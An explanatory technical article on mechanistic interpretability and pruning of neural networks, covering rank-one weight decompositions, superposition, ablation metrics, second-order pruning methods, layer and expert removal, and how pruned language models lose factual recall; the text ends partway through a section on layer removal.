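# Parameter decomposition, pruning and the search for mechanisms in neural network weights

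## Weights, activations and the search for mechanisms

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. People choose the form of the program, and a training procedure then adjusts the weights a little at a time until the program does its task well. Language models, which predict text and underlie chatbots, have from millions to trillions of weights. Inspecting a single weight seldom reveals what it is for. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour from what goes on inside it. Much of the field looks for mechanisms, which are parts of the learned computation that each do one job and are used on some inputs but not others.

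Pruning and parameter decomposition both involve removing parts of a network's weights. Pruning permanently deletes weights, usually to make a network smaller, and can often delete most of them with little loss of average performance. Parameter decomposition, a family of methods that dates from 2025, rewrites all the weights as a sum of parts and learns which parts a given input needs. In both cases, a researcher who removes a part and sees the same output may conclude that the part does not help explain the behaviour. Whether that follows depends on what counts as a part, as removal and as the same output.

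### Layers and transformers

A layer of a network multiplies its input vector, an ordered list of numbers, by a matrix of weights, so each number in the result is a weighted sum of the input numbers. For example, the matrix W with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) turns the input (1, 0) into (3, 1) and the input (1, −1) into (2, −2). A nonlinearity is then applied to each number separately. The simplest, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged, so (2, −2) becomes (2, 0). Without a nonlinearity between them, two successive matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, so there would be no benefit to adding layers. Each number the nonlinearity outputs is the activation of one neuron. The word "activation" also covers any other number or vector the network computes while processing an input. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training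 ends.

The transformer, the dominant design for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each. Interpretability researchers still use the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which calls this running vector the residual stream. The stream starts as a vector that stands for the token, and every layer computes something from it and adds the result back in, so at any depth it equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer "reads" the stream by multiplying it by one matrix and "writes" to it through another.

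Attention layers move information between tokens. Each layer contains several heads working in parallel, and each head has four matrices. The query and key matrices determine which tokens the head takes information from. They turn each token's stream vector into a short query vector and a short key vector. The head takes the dot product of the current token's query with each available key (the sum of the products of matching entries), divides it by the square root of the number of entries in a key, and applies softmax, a function that makes the scores positive and rescales them to sum to one. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become shares of 0.88 and 0.12. The value and output matrices determine what information the head moves. The value matrix gives each token a value vector, the head averages these vectors in the proportions given by softmax, and the output matrix maps the average back into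 the stream.

Between the attention layers sit MLP layers (for multi-layer perceptron), which treat each token separately:

MLP(h) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the stream vector, and b₁ and b₂ are learned numbers called biases. W₁ maps h into a wider space, typically with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and W₂ maps the result back to the stream's width. Newer models use variants of both kinds of layer (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). After the last layer, a final matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

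### Splitting a matrix into pieces

Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix is the product uvᵀ of a column vector u and a row vector vᵀ. It maps an input x to u multiplied by the dot product of v and x. The output therefore depends only on the component of x along v, and it always lies along u.

The matrix W above is the sum of two such pieces. Piece A reads the direction (1, 1) and writes (2, 2); both of its rows are (2, 2). Piece B reads (1, −1) and writes (1, −1); its rows are (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

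| Input | A writes | B writes | Sum, equal to W times the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | (4, 4) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (1, −1) | (3, 1) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |

On the input (1, 1), removing piece B would not change the output, but removing any one of the four weights in W would. Setting the top-right weight to zero, for instance, changes the output from (4, 4) to (3, 4). Testing the weights one at a time would therefore not reveal that B can be removed on this input.

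This split is not unique. W is also the sum of a piece that reads only the first coordinate and writes (3, 1) and a piece that reads only the second and writes (1, 3). With that split, both pieces contribute to the output for (1, 1). There are infinitely many other splits, including some with more than two pieces. The matrix alone does not determine which one is right, so the choice must also depend on the inputs the network processes and on what later layers do with the result.

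*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) describes two ways weights can go unused on an input. The direction they read may be orthogonal to the activation, as with B on (1, 1), or a ReLU may block their effect. On the input (1, −1), for example, the second neuron receives −2 and outputs 0. Halving the weights that feed it changes the −2 to −1, but the neuron still outputs 0.

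### Superposition

Networks seem to represent more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is in Hebrew") than they have dimensions. Researchers call this superposition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in small trained networks, including one that fits five features into two dimensions. The five features can be pictured as arrows of length one, spaced evenly around a circle. When one feature is present, reading along its own arrow gives 1, reading along the two neighbouring arrows gives 0.31, and reading along the two far ones gives −0.81. The readings along the other four arrows are interference, and a bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU sets them all to zero, leaving 0.69 for the feature that is present. If several features were often present together, the errors would add up, so the arrangement helps only when each feature is rare. For large language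 models, superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, though much of the field works on the assumption that it holds.

If the features on both sides of a weight matrix share dimensions, the connections between those features have to share them too. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) showed in toy networks that some of the resulting connections are by-products of this sharing and either do nothing for the network's performance or make it worse. They call these interference weights.

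### Measuring what a removal does

Ablating part of a network means setting it to zero, or scaling it down, and seeing what changes. A mask is a list of multipliers that set how much of each part to keep. Applied to the pieces A and B, the mask (1, 0) keeps A and deletes B, while (1, 0.5) keeps A and half of B. The full matrix maps the input (1, 0) to (3, 1). With the first mask the output becomes (2, 2), and with the second it becomes (2.5, 1.5).

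A language model outputs a set of probabilities, which researchers compare in two ways. Cross-entropy loss measures how well the model predicted the token that actually came next. It equals −ln p nats, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 nats and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, without using the true token. If the original model gives the possible tokens probabilities pᵢ and the ablated model gives them qᵢ, the divergence is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

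An unchanged average loss does not prove that an ablation left a model's predictions unchanged, because increases and decreases in loss can cancel. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and an ablation moves their probabilities from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5). The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.19 nats whichever token comes next, but the loss rises by 0.47 nats if the first token is correct and falls by 0.92 if the second is. If the first token is correct about 66% of the time, the average loss stays the same even though every prediction has changed.

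Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, apply both measures, effectiveness and helpfulness, to single connections in a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Uniform guessing would give a loss of 8.32 nats per token, and training reduced the model's loss to about 3.33. The connections are "virtual" weights, products of the model's matrices along a path, for example from an input token straight to the logits. A virtual weight's effectiveness is an estimate of the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without it. Its helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they ablate it.

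The two can differ, and neither tracks the size of the weight. After the token "IN", as in the capitalised word ACETYLCHOLINE, the largest direct connection favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection is about a thousandth as effective as the strongest connections from the same token, and its small effect is harmful. Deleting the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. That figure does not apply to the model's own weights, because the expansion turns 2.9 million weights into roughly 331 million virtual ones, and deleting a virtual weight does not correspond to any edit of the original weights.

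### Which parts to look for

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) collects evidence that the neurons, attention heads and layers designers build into a network are poor units for explaining how it works. Many neurons and attention heads are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Some representations also seem to spread over several layers. A neuron-by-neuron account of a network would be accurate, but it would be long, and each entry would combine several functions.

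The case against neurons has weakened somewhat in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for subject-verb agreement ("the parents are", "the parent is") in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They replaced everything outside the set with its average activation and checked that the model still preferred the right verb, then replaced the set itself and checked that the preference vanished. A set of around 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. Earlier comparisons had measured MLP layers after the matrix W₂, where individual coordinates have no special significance. Measuring the neurons themselves, before W₂, shrank the sets about a hundredfold, and a better method of scoring neurons closed the rest of the gap with learned features. Cammarata, cited in *Large-scale Neuron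 Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), also proposes that much apparent polysemanticity comes from generalisation across related patterns. If so, a neuron's triggers have more in common than people can see. However, the agreement tests covered only four sentence templates, and the same neurons may do other things on other text, so neurons remain doubtful as units for a whole network.

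Most researchers who gave up on neurons turned to other ways of dividing up the activations. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Sparse autoencoders have found directions that people can interpret, but their reconstructions contain errors. In 2024, replacing activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a 16-million-entry dictionary raised the loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

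A post from the safety organisation Apollo Research, *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, makes a more basic objection. Activations contain structure from the data that the network never uses, and the activations alone do not show which part it does use. One of the post's examples is an MLP with ten neurons that learns to output x² when given x. Its activations have ten dimensions, but the output matrix reads only one direction. Decomposing the activations alone is unlikely to find that direction, whereas it can be read directly from the output matrix. In another example, a network represents red and blue squares and circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder with four entries will learn "blue square", "red circle" and so on, because then one entry is active at a time instead of two, so its dictionary does not match the network's computation.

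Some researchers moved to studying the weights mainly because activations show what a network represents on an input, while the weights, together with the nonlinearities, do the transforming. Bushnaq and colleagues also raise a practical problem with transcoders, which are wide, sparse substitutes trained to imitate a layer. Because a transcoder has a different form from the original layer, its account of the layer does not show which weights to edit, and it may fail on inputs unlike its training data.

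Most work has still focused on activations, for good reasons. Networks have far fewer activations than weights, as Apollo acknowledges in its post. A reader replying to the post raised a harder problem. Someone could know everything about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B, but still have no idea whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are. Parameter decomposition partly addresses this problem by running the network on data to find which parts of the weights each input needs.

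### Two senses of "this weight matters"

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, illustrate the idea with the fact that the sky is blue. They contend that even if a network stores this fact across many neurons in several layers, a single vector, as long as the full list of weights, holds it and nothing else. Shrinking the weights along that vector changes the output on text that calls for the fact. On all other text, subtracting the vector entirely has no effect, so a removal test would show a change on very few inputs even though the vector has a specific function.

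A weight can matter because removing it changes the output, or because it belongs to a part whose job someone can state. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make nearly the same distinction between causal relevance and causal role. The top-right entry of W is causally relevant, since removing it changes the output on (1, 1), but it does not clearly have a causal role, because it is a mixture of pieces A and B and has no job of its own under that split. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) measures the two separately in transformers trained so that most weights are exactly zero. For each remaining weight, it records the effect on cross-entropy and whether an automated test finds the weight interpretable.

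Ablation is an unreliable test even of causal relevance, because the rest of the system reacts to it. Hu and colleagues give the example of a song region in the zebra finch brain. Suddenly silencing the region disrupts the bird's singing at once, but after a permanent lesion the song recovers. The sudden intervention upset downstream circuits, which made the region look more necessary than it was. In transformers, ablation can instead understate a component's importance. When researchers ablate an attention head, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input, so a head that normally contributes to the output can look dispensable.

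## How pruning ranks weights and how many it can remove

Researchers often report that a network can lose half its weights, or 90% of them. This fraction of weights set to zero is called the sparsity. A reported sparsity has a definite meaning only if the researchers also specify how much worse the network may perform (the tolerance), what kind of input they use to measure performance (the test distribution) and whether the remaining weights may change.

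Let w be the trained weights, L(w) the average loss on the test distribution, and m a mask of zeros and ones. The network is prunable to sparsity s within a tolerance ε if some mask with a fraction s of zeros satisfies

L(m ⊙ w) ≤ L(w) + ε

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. If the remaining weights may change, it is enough that L(m ⊙ w′) ≤ L(w) + ε for some new weights w′. The change can be a single correction by formula, a period of further training, or even a restart from the values the weights had early in training. Unlimited change would amount to training a new sparse network, so the amount matters too.

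Changing any of the four conditions can change the answer. Researchers usually report language-model results as perplexity, which is e raised to the average cross-entropy loss. A model that always narrowed the next token down to ten equally likely candidates would have a perplexity of 10. LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023, scores 5.68 on WikiText-2, a standard test set of Wikipedia text. Wanda, the pruning method from *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023), raises this to 7.26 at 50% sparsity. For lower sparsities, *AutoAssumption* (2026) reports 5.82 at 20%, 6.00 at 30% and 6.39 at 40%. Wanda can therefore remove 20% of the weights but not 30% if the tolerance is a 0.2 rise in perplexity, and it can remove 40% if the tolerance is a rise of 1.

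Wanda does not adjust the weights it keeps. At 70% sparsity this gives a perplexity of 84.5, which falls to 29.65 if the remaining weights are adjusted to compensate for the removed ones. The effect of pruning also depends on the test distribution. In *Prune, Don't Merge*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) removed half the experts (parallel blocks within a layer, explained below) from a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model. The pruned model kept 99.1% of its original score on three classification and extraction tasks from a web-hosting company, but only 70.3% on two writing tasks.

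The definition requires only that some mask works, and there are too many masks to try them all. A pruning method therefore gives only a lower limit on how many weights can be removed. Deleting the smallest half of LLaMA-7B's weights gives a perplexity of 17.29, while Wanda also removes half the weights and gives 7.26. So the failure of one method does not prove that a network needs its weights.

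### From magnitude to second-order scores

The simplest method, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero. In 1989 Le Cun, Denker and Solla proposed a different ranking in *Optimal Brain Damage*. They defined a weight's saliency as the change in the loss when someone deletes it. Deleting every weight in turn to measure this would take too long, so they estimated it from the shape of the loss around the trained weights. If each weight wᵢ changes by δwᵢ, the loss E changes by

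δE = Σ gᵢ δwᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢ δwᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼ δwᵢ δwⱼ + higher-order terms

where the third sum runs over pairs of different weights. Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss along weight i, hᵢᵢ is its curvature along that weight, and hᵢⱼ describes how two weights interact. The matrix H of all these second derivatives is the Hessian.

Three approximations simplify the expression. Training has converged, so the slopes are zero. The interactions are negligible, so deleting several weights costs the sum of what each costs alone. The higher-order terms are negligible too. Deleting weight k means δwₖ = −wₖ, which leaves the score

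sₖ = ½ hₖₖ wₖ²

A large weight can have a low score if changing it barely affects the loss. In a 2,578-weight network that read handwritten digits, deleting the lowest-scoring weights raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest ones. The predicted rise matched the actual rise up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights, after which the neglected terms mattered. With retraining, about 1,500 weights could be removed with almost no change in performance.

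A few years later Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the interactions and let the other weights move to make up for the loss. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, looks for the change δw that minimises ½ δwᵀHδw while bringing weight k to zero. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint, the quantity to minimise is

½ δwᵀHδw + λ(δwₖ + wₖ)

Setting its derivative to zero gives δw = −λH⁻¹eₖ, where eₖ is the vector with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. The constraint then requires λ = wₖ/[H⁻¹]ₖₖ, so

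δw = −(wₖ/[H⁻¹]ₖₖ) H⁻¹eₖ, at a cost of wₖ²/(2[H⁻¹]ₖₖ)

The change δw deletes weight k and adjusts all the others, and the resulting increase in loss is the weight's score. If H has no off-diagonal entries, the score reduces to that of Optimal Brain Damage and the other weights don't change. If the diagonal entries are also all equal, the ranking is the same as ranking by magnitude.

A linear neuron with two weights is enough to show the disagreement with ranking by magnitude. It computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, and receives the inputs (4, 1) and (0, 1) equally often, so its outputs are 6 and 2. The loss is half the average squared change in the output. This makes h₁₁ the average of x₁², which is 8, h₂₂ the average of x₂², which is 1, and h₁₂ the average of x₁x₂, which is 2.

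| | Delete w₁ | Delete w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 1 | 2 |
| Optimal Brain Damage score | 4 | 2 |
| Outputs, other weight fixed | 2 and 2 | 4 and 0 |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon score | 2 | 1 |
| Other weight after compensation | w₂ = 4 | w₁ = 1.5 |
| Outputs after compensation | 4 and 4 | 6 and 0 |

Magnitude pruning deletes w₁, which increases the loss twice as much as deleting w₂ would, whether or not the remaining weight is adjusted. The scores are exact here because the loss is quadratic. Adjusting w₁ to compensate for deleting w₂ halves the increase in loss. This adjustment makes the first output exactly right but leaves the error in the second unchanged.

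The two second-order methods always pick the same weight when there are only two to choose from, but they can differ when there are more. Hassibi and Stork trained a nine-weight network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each picked a different weight to delete. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still do the task, and retraining did not fix the other two. In other training runs, magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage sometimes picked the correct weight, and Optimal Brain Surgeon always did.

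Each of these scores estimates how much removing a weight would change the loss on a given mix of inputs. It does not depend on what x₁ and x₂ represent or what the neuron is for, and it contains no information about what the weight does. If the neuron received only the input (0, 1), deleting w₁ would leave the loss unchanged and deleting w₂ would raise it by 2, so the ranking would reverse even though the weights were the same. Hassibi and Stork hoped that pruning would help people understand networks. On one benchmark based on logical rules, they cut a network from 58 weights to 14 without losing accuracy. They judged the smaller network simple enough for a separate method to recover the rules, which the scores do not provide.

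### Scoring one layer at a time

The digit network's Hessian had about 6.5 million entries. That of a model with seven billion weights would have 49 quintillion. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, made the calculation feasible by pruning each weight matrix separately and trying to preserve its output. For a matrix W whose inputs on some sample text are the columns of X, their method seeks a mask M and new weights Ŵ that minimise

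‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖²

This is the same problem as in the two-weight example, with many more weights and inputs. It is exactly quadratic, so the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula gives the best compensation for deleting any one weight. All the rows of W act on the same inputs, so they start with the same Hessian, which is proportional to XXᵀ. Once pruning has removed different weights from different rows, each row needs its own matrix inverse. SparseGPT avoids this by working through the columns from left to right and adjusting only the weights further right to compensate, so all rows can share one sequence of inverses. The compensation is less complete, but the method could prune a 175-billion-weight model in about four hours on one graphics processor.

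Wanda simplifies the score further. Ignoring the off-diagonal entries of XXᵀ turns the SparseGPT score into the square of

|Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares of input j over the sample text. Wanda ranks the weights by this product. In the two-weight example the input norms are 4 and 1.41, which gives scores of 4 for w₁ and 2.83 for w₂, so Wanda also deletes w₂.

The size of the inputs matters because a few activation dimensions in large language models are about 100 times larger than the rest. Sun and colleagues measured how much this contributes to magnitude pruning's failure by pruning LLaMA-7B to 50% sparsity in two ways. Perplexity was 17.29 when they ranked all the weights of a layer together by magnitude, and 8.86 when they compared only weights that multiply the same input, so that the input's size didn't affect the ranking.

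Preserving each layer's output is only a proxy for preserving the model's predictions. *S³* (2026) describes a variant of Optimal Brain Surgeon that changed layer outputs less than SparseGPT did in three Qwen3 models. Yet on the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, the variant had a worse perplexity (154) than SparseGPT (126). The unpruned model's perplexity was 26.

*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) returns to the loss of the whole model and scores each weight by its size times its average absolute gradient. Optimal Brain Damage treats the gradient as zero, but gradients on separate batches of text can be large in opposite directions and cancel when averaged. At 90% sparsity, taking the absolute value only after averaging raised the perplexity from 20.98 to 33.22.

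### What counts as one removal

Unstructured pruning can delete any individual weight. The scattered zeros it leaves make a model faster only with suitable software, so engineers also use more regular patterns. The 2:4 pattern keeps at most two of every four consecutive weights, which some Nvidia chips can exploit. Structured pruning removes whole rows, columns, neurons or attention heads. Layer pruning and expert pruning remove even larger parts. Not every method suits every model. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) did not test two structured methods on Qwen3.5 because they do not directly support its newer attention-like layers.

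Pruning raises perplexity more when the removed weights must fit a fixed pattern. With half its weights removed by Wanda, LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 7.26 when any weights in a row could be removed and 11.53 under the 2:4 pattern.

A layer can be removed from a transformer because the remaining layers still read and write the same residual stream. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) grouped layers in pairs and tried every allowed combination of removals, up to a limit, in four models. The search covered about 53,000 pruned models and found the true best choice within those limits, which studies of individual weights cannot do. For most layers, removing two that were close together did more damage than the sum of removing each alone, so the additive assumption of Optimal Brain Damage fails for layers as well. When four or more pairs were removed, the best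 choice always split the removals into separate runs of layers.

They then repaired each gap with a linear map, fitted to the intact model's activations and folded into the weights of the layer before the gap. With these repairs, the best layers to remove usually formed one continuous block, or a block plus one short run. The intact Llama-3.1-8B has a perplexity of 13.7 on their test. Removing the best eight layers for a model without repairs raised it to 33.6, and repairing that pruned model lowered it to 26.8. Removing the best eight layers for a repaired model gave 22.2 after repair. Adjusting the remaining weights therefore affected which layers could be removed as well as how many.

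The results also depend on the test used to choose layers and measure the damage. Removing a quarter of the layers, chosen to keep WikiText perplexity low, left Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B with 24–28% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives about 25%. Removing a different quarter left them with 67.1% and 68.4%. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that long reasoning breaks down when far fewer layers are removed than perplexity suggests.

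### Removing experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many smaller MLPs, called experts. A learned router sends each token to a few experts, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportions called gates, which the router sets. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) scores each expert by multiplying its gate by the length of its output vector and averaging over the tokens the router sends it. The method deletes the lowest-scoring experts in each layer, and the router chooses among the rest. Each token still uses as many experts as before, so the pruning mainly saves memory.

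Averaging over only those tokens protects experts that the router uses rarely but that contribute a lot when it does. Ranking experts by how often the router uses them can remove these experts. Removing half the experts in Qwen3-Coder-480B cut the average coding score from 63.6% to 1.0% with frequency ranking, but only to 61.9% with REAP. This protection covers only the kinds of text in the sample used to compute REAP's scores. When Lasby and colleagues computed the scores on general web text instead of code, coding accuracy collapsed, in some models to zero.

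### How many weights language models can lose

The 2023 results showed that large language models could lose half their weights with little further work. When SparseGPT removed half the weights of OPT-175B, an open model from Meta, perplexity fell from 8.35 to 8.21. This slight improvement appeared to be specific to that test set. Magnitude pruning worked on this model only up to about 10% sparsity, whereas SparseGPT reached 60% with a comparable rise in perplexity. Smaller models in the family lost more accuracy at 50% sparsity, with perplexity rising from 14.62 to 17.46 in the 1.3-billion-weight version.

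Larger models still tend to lose less performance when pruned. In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), removing 20% of Qwen3-32B lowered its average score from 72.1% to 71.1%, while Qwen3-4B fell from 65.4% to 63.0%. The gap was much wider at 50%, as the table shows. The table's figures are percentages, except for the perplexities in the first row, where lower is better.

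| Model | Removed | Test | Intact | Pruned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Half the weights, 2:4 | WikiText-2 perplexity | 16.4 | 27.9 | *S³* |
| Qwen3-4B | 50%, structured | Zero-shot tasks | 65.4 | 47.6 | *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* |
| Qwen3-32B | 50%, structured | Zero-shot tasks | 72.1 | 66.5 | *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* |
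| Qwen3.8-27B | 16 of 64 layers, with repair | Five multiple-choice tasks | 72.8 | 66.8 | Su and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Half the experts | Coding | 55.8 | 54.1 | Lasby and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Half the experts | Multiple choice | 72.1 | 50.3 | Lasby and colleagues |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Half the experts | SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 54.0 | 52.2 | Lasby and colleagues |
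| Kimi-K2 | Half the experts | SWE-bench Verified | 55.4 | 57.6 | Lasby and colleagues |
| Kimi-K2 | Half the experts | Multi-turn tool use | 35.5 | 16.4 | Lasby and colleagues |

The results for the two largest models each come from a single pruning run, so Kimi-K2's gain on SWE-bench is probably noise, but its loss on tool use is too large to be noise. Rasymas and Kvedaras also found large differences between models pruned at the same setting. With half its experts removed, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, a 2026 model from Nvidia, kept 79.9% of its score on the classification and extraction tasks and 42.8% on the writing tasks, well below the Qwen3 figures.

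The highest sparsities depend on further training. Randrianantenaina and colleagues remove weights in 32 stages and train a small number of the remaining weights between stages. LLaMA-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 before pruning. At 90% sparsity, their method raises it to 20.98, compared with 1,369 for SparseGPT and 6,477 for Wanda. At 99% sparsity, their method gives 46.13.

Accuracy fell further than these perplexities might suggest. At 90% sparsity, the model averaged 38.8% on seven tasks, down from 60.2%. Magnitude pruning still scored 32.8% with a perplexity of about 48,000, so the model had lost most of its advantage over guessing. The mismatch between perplexity and accuracy is starker in *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026), where the method with the best average score on Qwen3-14B at 90% and 99% sparsity had infinite perplexity.

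When Randrianantenaina and colleagues ran the same 32 stages without training the remaining weights, perplexity with 90% of the weights removed was 463 instead of 20.98. The lower perplexity therefore depends on training the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones, and it does not show that the original network made no use of the weights they deleted.

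## What language models lose when they are pruned

At 30% sparsity, ten of the eleven published pruning methods that *AutoAssumption* compares barely change LLaMA-7B's average loss. But a small rise in the average can come from slightly worse predictions everywhere or from much worse predictions in a few places. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023), removing 30% of LLaMA-13B's weights with SparseGPT raised perplexity on web text from 6.6 to 6.8, which is a rise in average loss of 0.03 nats per token. The loss would rise by the same amount if 99 predictions in 100 stayed the same and, in the hundredth, the probability of the correct token fell from 0.8 to 0.04. If those hundredth tokens were the names and dates that complete facts, the model could lose most of its facts with almost no change in perplexity.

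### Facts fail before in-context learning

Jin and colleagues separately tested how well models recall facts from training and how well they use information in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. In closed-book tests the model sees only a question, while in open-book tests it also sees a passage that contains the answer. In DisentQA the passage gives a made-up answer that the model is supposed to repeat, so it cannot answer from memory. In the remaining tests, the prompt lists 32 rows of four numbers with a label for each, and the model has to label a new row. The labels follow a rule drawn at random for each prompt.

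The table gives the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5% of its original value in four OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion weights. The 5% is relative, so an accuracy of 60% could fall to 57%.

| Test | Help in the prompt | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, closed book | None | 30% |
| WebQuestions, closed book | None | 40% |
| TriviaQA, open book | Passage with the answer | 50% |
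| NaturalQuestions, open book | Passage with the answer | 60% |
| DisentQA | Passage with a made-up answer | 70% |
| Labels from a linear rule or small neural network | 32 labelled rows | 60% |
| Labels from a decision tree | 32 labelled rows | 70% |

Wanda gave the same order with a smaller gap: 30% for closed-book TriviaQA, 40% for open-book TriviaQA and 50% for the linear rule. Perplexity did not predict either ability well. At 60% sparsity, LLaMA-13B's perplexity had risen by half, to 10.0, but the four models still learned rules from the prompt almost as well as before pruning.

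Smaller models that were never pruned show the same pattern. Replacing OPT-30B with OPT-13B, which Meta trained separately on the same amount of text, reduced closed-book accuracy by more than 5%, whereas a model with 6.7 billion weights was enough for open-book questions. Jin and colleagues conjecture that the number of weights a model needs grows with the number of independent facts it stores, while a smaller, reusable set of weights can handle many kinds of in-context learning.

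Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing LLMs*, found a similar split in Vicuna, a chatbot made by training LLaMA further on conversations. Perplexity changed little up to 45–60% sparsity. On FreebaseQA, which tests recall of precise facts, the pruned models stayed within 5% of their original scores only up to 20–25% sparsity. When the prompt included relevant documents, Vicuna-7B stayed within 5% up to about 40% sparsity and Vicuna-13B up to about 50%. The pruned models still wrote fluent, coherent answers, but with wrong facts. Models pruned in regular patterns such as 2:4 lost more than 5% of their original scores on every kind of test.

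Pruning Vicuna-13B to the size of Vicuna-7B meant removing 46% of its weights. The pruned model scored 46.3% on the MMLU exam with SparseGPT, 45.3% with Wanda and 31.7% with magnitude pruning. The intact Vicuna-7B scored 46.7%, so all three methods removed the whole benefit of the larger model's size on this exam.

Pruned models seem to lose rarer facts more easily than common ones. *ACE-Compression* (2026) compares scores on C-Eval, which covers broad academic subjects, with scores on RoleEval, which asks about particular people and fictional characters. Pruned models generally keep less of their RoleEval score than of their C-Eval score, and the gap is wider than in models compressed by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits.

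*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) seems to show the opposite. It compared sparse autoencoders trained on three small models before and after pruning, and found that rarely active features survived better than frequently active ones. In 11 of 17 conditions, the rank correlation between how often features were active and how often they survived was −1, the strongest possible negative correlation. However, a surviving feature shows only that the pruned model still represents something, such as a person's name. The model may have lost the weights that connect the name to a birthplace.

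### Small weights and difficult tasks

In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) argue that the weights closest to zero hold knowledge that models need for difficult tasks. The name refers to the roughly 98% of human DNA that does not code for proteins, some of which turned out to have essential functions. The researchers varied task difficulty in six ways. For example, they gave Vicuna-7B the same exam questions with two, three or four possible answers, or with zero to five solved examples in the prompt. With five examples, they could delete the 14% of weights closest to zero without any loss of accuracy, but with none they could not. In general, models lost a larger share of their score on harder versions of a task when the same fraction of weights was deleted.

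Part of this pattern could come from the scoring. With two possible answers, guessing gives 50%, so a model that starts at 60% can lose only a sixth of its score before it reaches that level. With four, guessing gives 25%, so a model that starts at 45% can lose 44% of its score. The relative losses would differ even if pruning destroyed the same knowledge in both cases. This objection does not apply to another of the comparisons, in which Vicuna had to write out an answer it found in a passage. Longer passages made that task harder, and pruning did more damage on them too.

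The hypothesis also holds that the damage is irreparable. To test this, Yin and colleagues trained RoBERTa, an older language model, on individual tasks in four ways. They kept all the weights trainable, froze the small ones at their original values, deleted the small ones permanently, or deleted them and let them grow back. Both versions that started with the small weights intact did better than both versions that deleted them. The researchers could freeze the smallest 90% of the weights on easier tasks, and up to 70% on harder ones, without hurting performance. The small weights' original values therefore mattered more than the freedom to adjust them. But the damage is "irreparable" only in the sense that training on one task's data does not bring the knowledge back, and repeating the much longer original training might still do so.

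### Removing whole layers

Deleting entire layers can do a different kind of damage, leaving exam scores intact while harming other abilities. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for blocks of consecutive layers that barely turn the residual stream. If x is the stream vector that enters a block and y the one that leaves it, their measure is

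d = (1/π) arccos(x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖))

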